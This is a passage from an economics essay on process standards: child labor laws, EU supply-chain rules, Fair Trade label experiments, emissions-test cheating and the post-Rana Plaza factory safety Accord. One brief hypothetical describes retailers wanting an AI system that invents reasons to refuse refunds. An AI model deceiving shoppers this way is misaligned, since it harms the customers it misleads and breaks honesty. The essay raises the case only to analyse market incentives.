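Economists distinguish *product standards*, which apply to what a company sells, from *process standards*, which apply to how the company makes it. California's exhaust limits are a product standard, so a car maker that sells cars there cannot escape them by building the cars in Ohio. Child labor laws are process standards. A cotton mill could avoid the Massachusetts law by making its cloth in Georgia and still sell the cloth in Boston. The race to the bottom mostly concerns process standards, because cloth made by children can look the same as cloth made by adults.

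Governments can make a standard for how goods are produced into a condition of sale, as the Keating–Owen Act did. Justice Day objected to this when he wrote that the goods were harmless in themselves. Such standards are hard to enforce because inspecting the product isn't enough. An official at the border can test a car's exhaust, but to learn who made a piece of cloth, the official must visit the mill or trust someone who has. Alignment involves standards for both the product and how it is made. A regulator can test some of what an AI system does before it goes on sale, but the care its developer took in training is much harder to see from outside.

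### Recent loosening

Several American states have loosened their child labor laws since 2021. In 2023, Arkansas stopped requiring children under 16 to get a state permit before taking a job. The same year, Iowa let 14- and 15-year-olds work six hours on a school day and until nine in the evening, although federal law limits them to three hours and bars them from working past seven. Other states strengthened their laws. Colorado let children injured in illegal jobs sue their employers, and Virginia raised its fines for violations.

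The new laws don't look much like the cotton states' contest. Restaurants and shops lobbied for many of them when workers were scarce after the pandemic, and a restaurant in Des Moines does not compete with one in Denver. Supporters cited labor shortages and parents' rights, and seldom warned that employers would leave. The Fair Labor Standards Act also limits how far a state can go, because most employers must follow the federal limits on hours even where state law is looser.

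The European Union's retreat on supply chains is closer to the old argument over child labor laws. In 2024 it adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large companies to look for and act on human rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers. This is a process standard, a rule about how goods are made, and it covers a company's suppliers wherever they are. France had imposed a similar duty on its own large companies in 2017, and Germany followed in 2023, so French and German firms had an interest in extending the duty to the rest of Europe.

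In February 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting back the directive as part of what it called a simplification agenda. Member states' governments gave final approval on 24 February 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). The directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in sales. The thresholds are now 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026), so a clothing chain with 3,000 staff and €1 billion in sales no longer has to check its suppliers under EU law. National governments have until 26 July 2028 to write the remaining rules into their own laws, two years later than the original deadline, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

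Supporters of the cut said that European companies bore costs that foreign competitors avoided. That is only partly true of this directive, because it also covers foreign companies whose EU sales exceed a threshold, now €1.5 billion. A company above that threshold cannot escape the duty by moving its headquarters, only by selling less in the EU. The largest competitors within Europe would therefore have faced the same duty, but European exporters would still have competed in Asia or America with rivals that the directive did not cover.

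Foreign sellers could apply pressure too. Qatar, which supplies natural gas to Europe, threatened to sell it elsewhere if the directive led to fines. Bradford's first condition assumes that sellers need Europe more than Europe needs them, which is doubtful for gas.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), which tracks companies' conduct, calls the EU's cuts to the directive a "massive rollback" but still considers the remaining law a landmark, because it requires very large companies to examine their supply chains worldwide. No company is known to have left Europe or gone out of business because of the directive, since its duties had not yet applied to anyone when the EU cut them back. As with the child labor bills, lawmakers acted on a forecast of how competition would affect companies.

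## When customers pay for the standard

A firm can keep a costly standard without help from any government if its customers cover the cost. If buyers think clean steel is worth $5 a tonne more than dirty steel, the clean mill can charge $4 extra for its $3 filter, and both sides gain. This works only under certain conditions:

- Buyers value the standard enough to pay for it when they are spending their own money.
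- Buyers can tell which sellers meet the standard.
- Buyers are not the people who gain when a seller breaks it.

The last condition may not hold for the refund company. Its customers are retailers, and a retailer may be happy with an AI system that invents a reason to refuse a refund, because the shopper bears the loss. Such a retailer will pay for a system that breaks the standard, and better information only helps it find the seller most willing to supply one.

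Telling sellers apart is hard because most ethical standards, like the age limits in cotton mills, leave no trace in the product. Economists call a feature that buyers can't check even after using the product a *credence attribute*. A seller that pays farmers well can say so, but a seller that doesn't can say the same thing for free. A label from an independent certifier solves this problem if shoppers trust it and the standard behind it is strict. In Boston Review, a member of the Worker Rights Consortium, a group that monitors factories, complained that one rating scheme placed companies with a weak Fair Trade clothing standard above the only brand that paid its workers a living wage. (His group had helped to develop that brand.)

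### Labels in stores

Fair Trade is the best-known ethical label. In the early 2010s, certified coffee farmers received $1.35 a pound or the market price, whichever was higher, plus a premium of 20 cents. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, reports a test of the label in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. For four weeks, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bulk bins of the two best-selling certified coffees, while the other half used a label of the same size that showed only the brand. Then the stores swapped. Sales were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label than with the brand label, so the increase was not just the effect of having something colorful on the bin.

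They then raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound in half of the stores at a time, with a label explaining that the money supported Fair Trade. The more expensive coffee, a French roast, went from $11.99 to $12.99 and sold about as well as before, though the data are consistent with anything from a 13% fall in sales to an 18% rise. In earlier sales promotions, a 1% change in price had moved its sales by about 4%, so an 8% increase would normally have cut them by about a third. The cheaper coffee, a blend, went from $10.99 to $11.99 and lost 30% of its sales, roughly what an unlabeled coffee would have lost. Many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee still at $10.99.

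So the label was worth at least a dollar to one group of customers and very little to the other. The stores were in New England and belonged to a chain known for high prices and organic food. In a short survey there, 90% of shoppers could say what the label meant, while national surveys found that 23% to 39% of Americans recognized it.

Hiscox and Smyth, in *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, ran an earlier test in a fashionable home furnishings store in Manhattan in 2005. They put a "Fair and Square" sign beside one brand of towels and one brand of candles, saying that the workers had safe and fair conditions, and left a competing brand of each unlabeled. The sign alone raised sales by about 10%, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. When the store also raised the labeled brands' prices by 10% or 20%, sales rose by 16% to 34%.

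The sales figures are in dollars, so part of the increase is the higher price itself. Candle sales rose by 26% when prices were 20% higher, so the store sold only about 5% more candles. The store also never raised the price of an unlabeled brand, so shoppers may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality. The safest conclusion is that the store's customers, who could afford a $20 bath towel, did not leave when a labeled product cost 20% more. The competing towels lost about a quarter of their sales, and the store's total towel sales hardly changed.

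Later experiments also found effects that depended on the buyer. In *Buying Green?*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) ran an experiment in 419 regular and 155 outlet stores of the clothing company Gap. Labels about a program to reduce water pollution raised sales to women by about 8% but had no effect on sales to men. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin), a separate paper from the grocery store study, found that bidders in eBay auctions paid about 23% more for coffee with a Fair Trade label. *Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards* (Hiscox, Broukhim and colleagues) found that eBay bidders paid about 45% more for shirts with a fair labor label. Because the highest bidder wins an auction, these premiums reflect the keenest buyers, not the average one.

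### What people say and what they pay

Surveys suggest a much larger market than sales do. In a 1999 survey, 76% of people said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if someone certified that it was not made in a sweatshop. In 2006, more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers told researchers they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. A few years later, Fair Trade coffee made up about 3% of the coffee sold in American shops.

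Kimeldorf, Meyer and colleagues (2004), in *Consumers of the World Unite*, tested a similar claim in a Michigan department store by selling two groups of identical athletic socks, one labeled as made under good working conditions. At equal prices, 43% of buyers chose the labeled socks, and about 25% did when those socks cost more. The equal-price result is as informative as the other, because buyers who noticed the label, believed it and cared at all had no reason to choose the unlabeled pair.

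People answering a survey don't have to pay the higher price they say they would pay, and few want to tell an interviewer that they don't mind sweatshops. Surveys may still be useful for ranking standards. *Fast Fashion or Clean Clothes?*, which relies on what clothing buyers said they would do, reports that many of its results agree with those of field experiments. But a firm that set its price by survey percentages would not get most of the customers it expected.

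### Markets in the laboratory

Field experiments can't easily show whether buying and selling itself makes people care less about harm. Falk and Szech (2013) tried to isolate this effect in *Morals and Markets*, using surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have been killed. In one group, each participant chose alone whether to save a mouse or take €10 and have it killed. About 46% took the money. In another group, a seller who had been given a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse was killed if they made a deal. There, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In markets with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76%.

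By that measure, trading added about 26 to 30 deaths for every 100 mice. Sellers in a market may find it easier to blame the buyer, or may see others trading and conclude that trading is acceptable. In the larger market, sellers may also reason that a buyer they turn away can deal with another seller.

However, the people in the markets traded for ten rounds, while the people deciding alone chose once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of markets and repetition and traced the decline to repetition. People who faced the same choice repeatedly became more willing to do harm whether or not they were in a market. *Competition and Moral Behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) pooled 45 experiments that different research teams had designed to answer the same question, with about 18,000 participants in total. On average,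 competition made behavior slightly worse, and the results varied a lot with the design. An effect that small would be hard to notice next to a 10% difference in cost.

The experiment closest to the clean mill's situation is in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015). Sellers could make a cheap product that took money from a bystander or a more expensive one that didn't, and buyers chose between them. In Switzerland, many buyers paid extra for the harmless product and many sellers supplied it, even when the researchers added more sellers or made the harm harder to see. When the researchers repeated the experiment in China, the harmful product was considerably more common, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern for the bystander when buying than when making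 a similar choice outside the market.

### When customers want the violation

Most American states that require emissions tests for cars license private garages to carry them out. A driver whose car pollutes wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in where the driver goes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, so a station can't win customers by charging less. A test brings in $11 to $27, but a regular customer may spend over $2,000 a year on service and repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

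Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That is one more pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect is small, but several details suggest that it reflects cheating and not, say, newer cars in crowded areas:

- Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not pass more cars when they had neighbors.
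- Competition raised the pass rate of cars built before 2001, on which a mechanic can more easily erase the stored fault codes, and had almost no effect on newer ones.
- New stations reacted about four times as strongly to each competitor as established ones, probably because they had no regular customers yet and most of them would close within two years.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. When a new company entered, older cars became almost 10 percentage points more likely to pass at the existing stations. The pass rate on the emissions part of the test rose from about 90% to 95%, so the stations were failing half as many polluting cars. Most of the change came when a monopoly gained its first competitor. New York's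 stations already faced plenty of competition, which would explain why one more station made so little difference. When the economists used the New York method on Santiago, which also has many stations, they too found almost no effect.

They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% where a competitor entered, which seems like a lot for one extra pass per twenty old cars. The government mostly added stations where the number of cars was growing, so heavier traffic could account for part of the increase. The pass rates are stronger evidence, since the researchers followed the same cars at the same stations before and after. They recommend giving each area to a single company, chosen by auction.

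A stricter rule may not help when the customer and the inspector both want to avoid it. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions limits and found that more than half of the cars that should have been newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Credit ratings have the same structure. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and it wants a high rating. Investors who rely on the rating can lose money if it is too generous. Moody's and S&P dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. This evidence is more contested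 than the evidence on cars. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) argued that Fitch had grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways, and they found no effect once they controlled for those differences.

### How large a cost a premium can cover

The coffee experiment roughly shows how much cost willing buyers can support. Suppose a roaster sells only one of the two coffees and earns $4 a pound on it without a label. The table shows how much more per pound the roaster could spend on meeting the standard before it earned less than it would without the label.

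| Coffee | Labeled, usual price | Labeled, $1 more |
|---|---|---|
| French roast ($11.99) | $0.30 | $1.37 |
| Blend ($10.99) | $0.46 | Nothing |

At the usual price, the label attracts enough extra buyers to cover a cost of 2.5% to 4% of the price. That is more than the farmers' 20-cent premium, which helps explain why the stores had been charging the same for Fair Trade coffee as for other coffee. It is also more than most of the compliance costs that American factories report. But the extra sales come partly from competitors, so the gain would shrink if they all adopted the label.

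The higher price covers a cost of about 11% for the French roast and none for the blend. A seller whose customers came for low prices can therefore bear a small cost but can't raise its prices to cover it. Premiums of 10% or more seem to depend on a product that people already pay extra for, a label they recognize, and a victim they can picture, such as a poor farmer. Such premiums can support a constrained firm in part of a market while most customers buy something else.

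Customers are also more likely to pay for a standard when it applies to an ingredient that makes up little of the final price. A car contains roughly a tonne of steel, so the clean mill's filter would add about $3 to the cost of a car. Few drivers would object to that, but the carmaker chooses the mill, and it has to decide whether to pay the $3 when most of its customers will never ask which mill it used.

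## When large buyers enforce the standard: garment factories after Rana Plaza

Clothing brands are in much the same position as the carmaker. Few shoppers know which factory made a shirt, so the brand decides whether to pay for a safer one. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed, killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500. It housed five garment factories that made clothes for Western brands. Within three weeks, the first brands had signed a contract requiring them to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Versions of that contract have been in force since.

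### Audits that missed the danger

Bangladesh had safety laws but enforced them weakly. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) reports that officials lacked technical expertise and announced their visits in advance, and that a factory with violations could wait up to three years for the next visit. The Rana Plaza building had a permit for commercial use only and illegal alterations that made room for more factories. Labor organizations counted at least 128 deaths and 1,866 injuries in the garment industry in the year before the collapse, according to *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024).

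Brands relied on private audits. Auditors working for foreign buyers had visited at least two of the factories in Rana Plaza, but they checked things like pay, hours and fire exits, not the building's structure. Cracks appeared in the walls the day before the collapse. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, but the factories ordered their workers back the next morning.

Campaigners had already tried to get brands to sign a stronger, binding agreement. Gap helped write it but refused to sign in October 2012, according to Clean Clothes Campaign, a network that campaigns for garment workers. Gap kept its own factory monitoring, which gave unions no role and promised suppliers no extra money for safety.

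A brand acting alone often has little power over a supplier. Suppose a factory sells $10 million of clothes a year at a 5% margin and needs $500,000 of structural repairs. A buyer with 10% of the factory's orders brings in $50,000 of profit a year, or $250,000 over five years, so the owner would rather lose that buyer than pay for the repairs. If buyers with 60% of the orders together demand the repairs, the owner could lose $1.5 million of profit over the same five years, so he repairs the building.

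### What the brands signed

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between brands and trade unions. H&M, Tesco and Marks & Spencer were among the first to sign. The number of brands grew from 40 to 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. These were its main terms:

- An independent safety inspector ran the inspections, and neither brands nor unions could interfere without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence (clause 8). The inspector had to try to reach every factory within two years. A brand's own audits did not excuse its suppliers from an Accord inspection (clauses 9 and 10).
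- The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it (clause 11). The public could see which factories were dangerous, but not which brands bought from them (clause 19).
- Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines (clause 12). If repairs closed a factory, it had to keep paying its workers for up to six months (clause 13).
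- If a supplier refused to take part, its buyers had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it (clause 21).
- Brands had to negotiate terms that made repairs financially feasible for their main suppliers. They could also help in other ways, such as loans or paying for the work directly (clause 22).
- For the first two years, brands had to order at least as much from those suppliers as before, provided that the business was commercially viable and the factory complied (clause 23).
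- A committee with equal numbers of union and company members, chaired by the International Labour Organization (ILO), decided disputes. Either side could appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result (clause 5).

Brands also paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

Clause 21 gave the brands a combined power that none had alone. It also meant that a factory could no longer skip repairs and use the savings to win orders from brands in the Accord. Clause 23 addressed leakage, since a brand could otherwise have met its obligations by moving its orders to Vietnam, leaving Bangladeshi workers with neither safe factories nor jobs.

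The financial terms were vaguer than the inspection terms. Clause 22 set no price, and the words "commercially viable" in clause 23 gave brands a way to avoid its obligations. Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, welcomed the binding commitment but criticized the arbitration clause for not specifying where a case would be heard or which institution would run it.

Walmart and Gap stayed out of the Accord. Some companies feared lawsuits, according to Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)*. Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also ran inspections, training and a repair program for five years. It had 29 members and was much smaller than the Accord, though ten of them accounted for 23% of the revenue of the world's hundred largest retailers. Unions were not parties to the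 Alliance, and its members made weaker binding commitments, including on paying for repairs.

### What the inspectors found and fixed

FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an article by a Bangladeshi manufacturer, reports that by October 2018 inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations in the covered factories and confirmed that about 90% were fixed. TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) reports that the program covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers at the end of August 2026. By then, inspectors had made more than 76,000 visits and recorded almost 294,000 problems. Factories had completed 81% of repairs on average, and hundreds still had outstanding hazards.

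These totals show that factories did a lot of work, but not how much safer they became. A missing exit sign and a weak column each count as one problem. The fall from 90% to 81% is also hard to interpret, because new factories join with none of their repairs done and later inspections covered more hazards. The 2013 contract left out boilers, for example, and a boiler explosion at the Multifabs factory killed more than ten people in 2017. The current agreement covers boilers.

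The export factories have had no collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza since. That is weak evidence by itself, because such disasters were also rare before 2013. Fatal accidents continue. In September 2026 a gas cylinder exploded at a factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026).

### Working conditions and wages

Bossavie, Cho and Heath used six rounds of Bangladesh's national labor survey, from 2003 to 2016, to compare garment workers with workers in a mix of other industries, chosen because pay and conditions there had followed the same trends before the collapse. Garment workers' conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. If conditions follow a bell curve, that would move a worker from the middle of the range to better conditions than about two-thirds of workers.

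Women's wages rose 20% in 2013 relative to those of women in the comparison industries. The gain had disappeared by 2015, and in 2016 their wages were 20% to 25% lower. By then, women were working 3.4 more hours a week and were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract. The evidence on contracts is weaker because the comparison industries had not followed the same trend. Men's wages were about the same as in the comparison industries in 2015 and 2016.

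Bossavie and colleagues suggest that factories that had to spend more on working conditions made up some of the cost by paying lower wages. Women may have lost more because they have fewer job options outside the industry and their benefits cost more to improve. But the study can't separate the Accord's effects from those of other changes in 2013. The government raised the industry's minimum wage that December, and buyers became less willing to use subcontractors. The survey also includes workers in factories that neither program inspected.

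### A randomized trial of safety committees

Boudreau's study isolates the effect of enforcement much better, though for a cheaper standard than structural repairs. After the collapse, Bangladesh required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The Alliance planned to enforce this law on its suppliers in stages, so Boudreau randomly chose which of 84 factories would go first. The factories employed nearly 92,000 people and did not know they were in an experiment. Half of the factories received some training for committee members and six months of close monitoring, including regular reports, phone calls and visits.

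After about five months:

- Compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the other factories, mostly because committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments.
- Scores on an index of physical safety and awareness were 0.16 standard deviations higher.
- In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care was 15% to 16% lower.
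- Recorded injuries rose slightly, because workers or committees reported more minor ones.

Wages, employment and productivity did not measurably change. The best estimates of the effect on productivity were slightly positive, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 2.3% to 3.4%, depending on the measure. A loss near the top of that range would take more than half the profit of a factory with a 5% margin, so the trial doesn't show that enforcement was free.

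Nearly all of the improvement came from well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not become safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A few months later the gain in compliance remained, but the safety gain was no longer statistically significant.

Boudreau suggests that factories had not set up the committees on their own, despite their apparently low cost, because factories gained little from them and owners feared that workers who could bargain over safety would go on to bargain over pay. She also describes a study of Gap's suppliers by Amengual and Distelhorst (2019), which found that a failing audit grade improved compliance when it came with a threat to reduce orders. This finding supports the idea behind clause 21.

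### Whether Bangladesh lost business

Overall, buyers did not leave Bangladesh, which suggests the new rules did not make its clothes uncompetitive. The industry exported about $28 billion of clothes a year in the mid-2010s and now exports around $38 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh garment workers win 36% wage rise after weeks of protests* (2026). Bangladesh is still the world's second-largest clothing exporter, after China, and the industry employs about four million people. We don't know how much it would have exported without the Accord. Very low wages and duty-free access to the European Union probably helped it absorb costs that would have hurt another country more.

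Koenig and Poncet's *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices* uses monthly customs records to compare French importers whose suppliers had worked in Rana Plaza with other French importers. French textile imports from Bangladesh kept rising after the disaster. The retailers linked to the building did not cut their total imports, but they bought relatively less from Bangladesh and more from Portugal, Morocco and Turkey, according to the Paris School of Economics' summary of the research, *The effect of the Rana Plaza collapse on multinational firms' imports* (2021).

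The brands that journalists and activists had named moved some of their orders elsewhere, while other buyers kept buying from Bangladesh. The retailers were probably protecting their reputations, since their new suppliers were closer to France and probably not cheaper. This partly supports the complaint in *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, from the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, that the response to Rana Plaza drove multinationals away. But the bad publicity alone might have driven them away, and the industry as a whole did not shrink.

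Some factories did close. The number registered with the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), the factory owners' association, fell noticeably after the collapse, and some owners couldn't afford the repairs. Total garment employment didn't fall, so larger factories probably took over much of their work. In Costa Rica, research cited by Boudreau found that suppliers lost sales and jobs when multinational buyers enforced labor standards, while the workers who stayed earned more. The same may have happened within Bangladesh, with the losses falling on small factories that had competed by ignoring safety.

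Some of the work may also have moved to uninspected factories. Bossavie and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories were unregistered subcontractors, many in buildings not meant for industry.

### Who paid for the repairs

The main objection to this arrangement is that brands demanded safer factories while paying them less. Mark Anner, a labor researcher at Penn State, surveyed 223 Bangladeshi factories and analyzed trade data. His *Binding Power* (2018) contrasts the progress on building safety with a "sourcing squeeze," in which brands push down prices and shorten deadlines. According to Apparel Insider's *Supplier squeeze hampers CSR efforts Bangladesh*, he found that the price brands paid had fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza and that suppliers' profit margins had fallen by 13.3% between 2011 and 2016.

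The 13% figure covers only men's and boys' cotton trousers sold to the United States. The price of T-shirts sold to the European Union, a much larger market for Bangladesh, fell by about 5%, according to Quartz's *Five years after Rana Plaza*. Anner argued that cotton prices can't explain the fall, since they rose by more than 20% between 2015 and 2017. Cotton was slightly cheaper in 2017 than in 2013, but the difference was far too small to explain a 13% drop.

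It is less clear whether the Accord contributed to the lower prices. Brands may have taken advantage of the repairs, or they may have bargained as hard as they always had with thousands of competing suppliers. To tell which, we would need to compare prices for factories that had to make repairs with prices for similar factories that didn't, in Bangladesh or elsewhere.

If the 13.3% fall in margins is proportional, it reduced a 5% margin only to about 4.3%. The repairs in the earlier example would cost $100,000 a year for five years, or 1% of sales, which alone would cut a 5% margin to 4%. Anner's survey covers years when factories were paying for repairs, so the repairs may have caused some of the decline.

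But Bossavie and colleagues agree with the central complaint that the factories themselves paid for most of the repairs, even though clause 22 required the brands to make them affordable. In 2016, unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to make their suppliers complete repairs on time and for not helping them pay. Both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mainly to fix hazards in more than 100 factories, which is at most about $20,000 per factory. BenarNews' *Global Retailers Agree to Extend Safety Accord for Bangladesh Garment Workers* also mentions this settlement. Unions could therefore enforce the contract against a brand, but doing so moved little of the cost to the brands.

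Defenders of the arrangement can reply that safety improved even though suppliers paid. All the main export factories faced the same demand, so no complying factory lost orders to an unsafe neighbor that sold to the same brands. But Bangladeshi factories probably couldn't pass on as much of the cost as American concrete plants did, because they also compete with factories in Vietnam, Cambodia and India, which didn't have to make these repairs.

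The same problem came up over wages in November 2026, when the government raised the industry's minimum wage by 36%, to 17,000 taka ($135) a month, after weeks of protests. Owners estimate that this will add 5 to 15 cents to the cost of each garment, according to Ajker Patrika's *Wages Up, Questions Remain*. During the protests, buyers moved orders for 59 million garments worth $254 million to other countries, according to a BGMEA survey reported in Bangladesh Chronicle's *Labour unrest costs 317 RMG factories Tk8,184cr in lost production, orders*. Those orders averaged about $4.30 a garment, so the added cost would be roughly 1% to 3.5% of the price. A shopper would hardly notice it, but a factory with a 5% margin could lose most of its profit if its buyers refused to cover the increase. One owner told Ajker Patrika that owners could do nothing if the brands placed their orders elsewhere.

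The moved orders don't prove that buyers will leave over 15 cents, because the orders moved during strikes that delayed deliveries. The BGMEA's president also said production may in many cases have moved within Bangladesh. Republic World's *Bangladesh Agrees New Garment Workers' Pay Scale From December* quotes Selim Raihan, an economist at the University of Dhaka, who thinks the country could afford a significant raise if factories became more productive, and that brands should pay fairer prices.

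### How the Accord changed hands

Factory owners and government ministers in Bangladesh came to resent the Accord, a foreign body whose power to cut off suppliers let it decide which factories could export. Smart Jeans, a factory that had lost its orders under the Accord, went to the High Court in Dhaka, which ordered the Accord to close its local office by the end of November 2018. By then, more than 190 brands had signed a new three-year agreement that committed them to hand over the work to a national organization. After several postponements, the Accord reached a deal with the BGMEA in May 2019, and the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over in June 2020. The Alliance had closed when its five-year term ended in 2018.

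Brands, unions and factory owners have equal representation on the council's board. Under the International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023), the owners' share of the council's operating costs rose from 30% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 and 2026. This could weaken inspections, since owners want their factories to pass. But the owners do not control the board, and brands are still bound by a separate contract with the unions, governed by Dutch law. Each brand must still drop suppliers that refuse to cooperate, and the brands and unions can withdraw their support from the council.

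Brands and unions turned the contract into the International Accord in 2021 so that it could cover other countries, and started a program in Pakistan in 2023. In September 2026, the International Accord (2026) announced that it had a record 300 signatories, which buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. The current Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and by October the parties were preparing to negotiate a renewal.

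When the Pakistan agreement came up for renewal in January 2026, more than 100 brands signed again, but four declined, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, according to *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) by IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations in the Accord. On the anniversary of the Rana Plaza collapse, campaigners protested outside a Hugo Boss store in London over blocked exits and poor fire protection at the company's Pakistani suppliers. In October, Hugo Boss agreed to rejoin from January 2027, according to TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026).

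### Why the arrangement lasted

Hugo Boss depends on a famous name and had only eight main factories in Pakistan, so rejoining the Pakistan Accord probably cost it very little compared with months of bad publicity. LPP has more than 100 suppliers there, according to campaigners cited in FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026), and had bought from Rana Plaza. But few shoppers outside Central and Eastern Europe know its name, so campaigners can put much less pressure on companies like it, and almost none on a wholesaler that sells unbranded T-shirts.

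Membership is cheap even for large buyers. The 300 signatories each buy an average of about $87 million of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. The maximum annual fee under the current Bangladesh agreement, $250,000, would be about 0.3% of that. If brands had also paid for the repairs, fewer might have stayed. The Accord may have survived partly because brands kept its most expensive promise, clause 22, less than any other.

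The binding contract mattered because brands that sign pledges while a disaster is in the news can abandon them once the publicity fades. Under the Accord, unions could still take a brand to arbitration in 2016, when few journalists were writing about Rana Plaza. Each brand also knew that its competitors in the Accord would have to drop the same unsafe suppliers. But the contract bound only the brands that had signed, and only for a few years at a time, so they could leave at each renewal.

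Inspectors could also verify most of what the contract required. An engineer can measure a column or see that a door is locked, and anyone can read the report. It is much harder to check whether a factory has paid all its overtime or whether a price leaves its owner enough money for repairs. Even for buildings, inspectors could visit only the factories that brands listed, and an owner with a tight deadline can still send part of an order to an unlisted workshop.

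## When owners, staff and investors accept less: mission-driven firms

Bangladeshi factories paid for most of their repairs out of profits because their buyers insisted on the work. Some firms give up profit voluntarily to meet a standard. A *mission-driven firm*, whose owners or charter set a goal besides profit, can charge the same price as its rivals if its owners, investors or staff accept less in return.

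Suppose the clean mill sells a million tonnes a year at the dirty mill's price of $110, and its filter costs $3 million a year. The owner can pay for the filter by taking $7 of profit on each tonne where her rival takes $10. Her workers could instead cover it by taking a pay cut of about a sixth, since wages are 16% of sales, or roughly $18 a tonne. Investors could also cover it. If the mill cost $500 million to build, accepting a return of 7.4% instead of 8% would save it $3 million a year.

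If the rival cuts its price to $103, the clean mill only breaks even and the owner has no profit left to give up. A takeover can end the arrangement even when the mill is doing well. A buyer who would switch off the filter gains $3 million a year, worth $37.5 million at an 8% return, so it can outbid anyone who would keep the filter running by up to that amount. The mill may also have to borrow from people who want the full 8% if it needs a new furnace.

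### Owners who cannot cash in

The strongest protection against a takeover is an owner who will not sell. An *industrial foundation* is a nonprofit institution that owns a company and whose main purpose is usually to preserve it. The founder gives the foundation the shares and cannot take them back, and nobody has a personal claim on the profits. Bosch, Rolex and Tata have such owners. Industrial foundations are most common in Denmark, where they control Maersk and Novo Nordisk. They account for 10% of Danish private business and half of Danish research, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*.

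*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. An estimated 30% of foundation-owned firms survive past the age of 40, against 10% of other firms. The odds that a firm would close or be absorbed by another company in a given year were 36% lower under foundation ownership, and 58% lower among firms with at least 100 employees. Compared with family-owned firms, though, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

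Foundation-owned firms borrow less, which probably helps them survive. Equity funds 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other firms, so they can absorb more bad years, as Dutta and Radner's model would suggest. Patient owners can still be strict with managers. After a loss, managers were more likely to leave a foundation-owned firm than a family firm, perhaps because owner-managers find it hard to fire themselves or their relatives.

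The survival figures overstate the advantage of foundation ownership, because a founder can only donate a company that still exists. Suppose founders typically donate when the company is 20 years old, and a third of ordinary firms survive that long. If 10% of all ordinary firms reach 40, then 30% of those that reach 20 also reach 40, and the whole advantage disappears. These numbers are invented, but Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that how foundations begin explains part of the gap.

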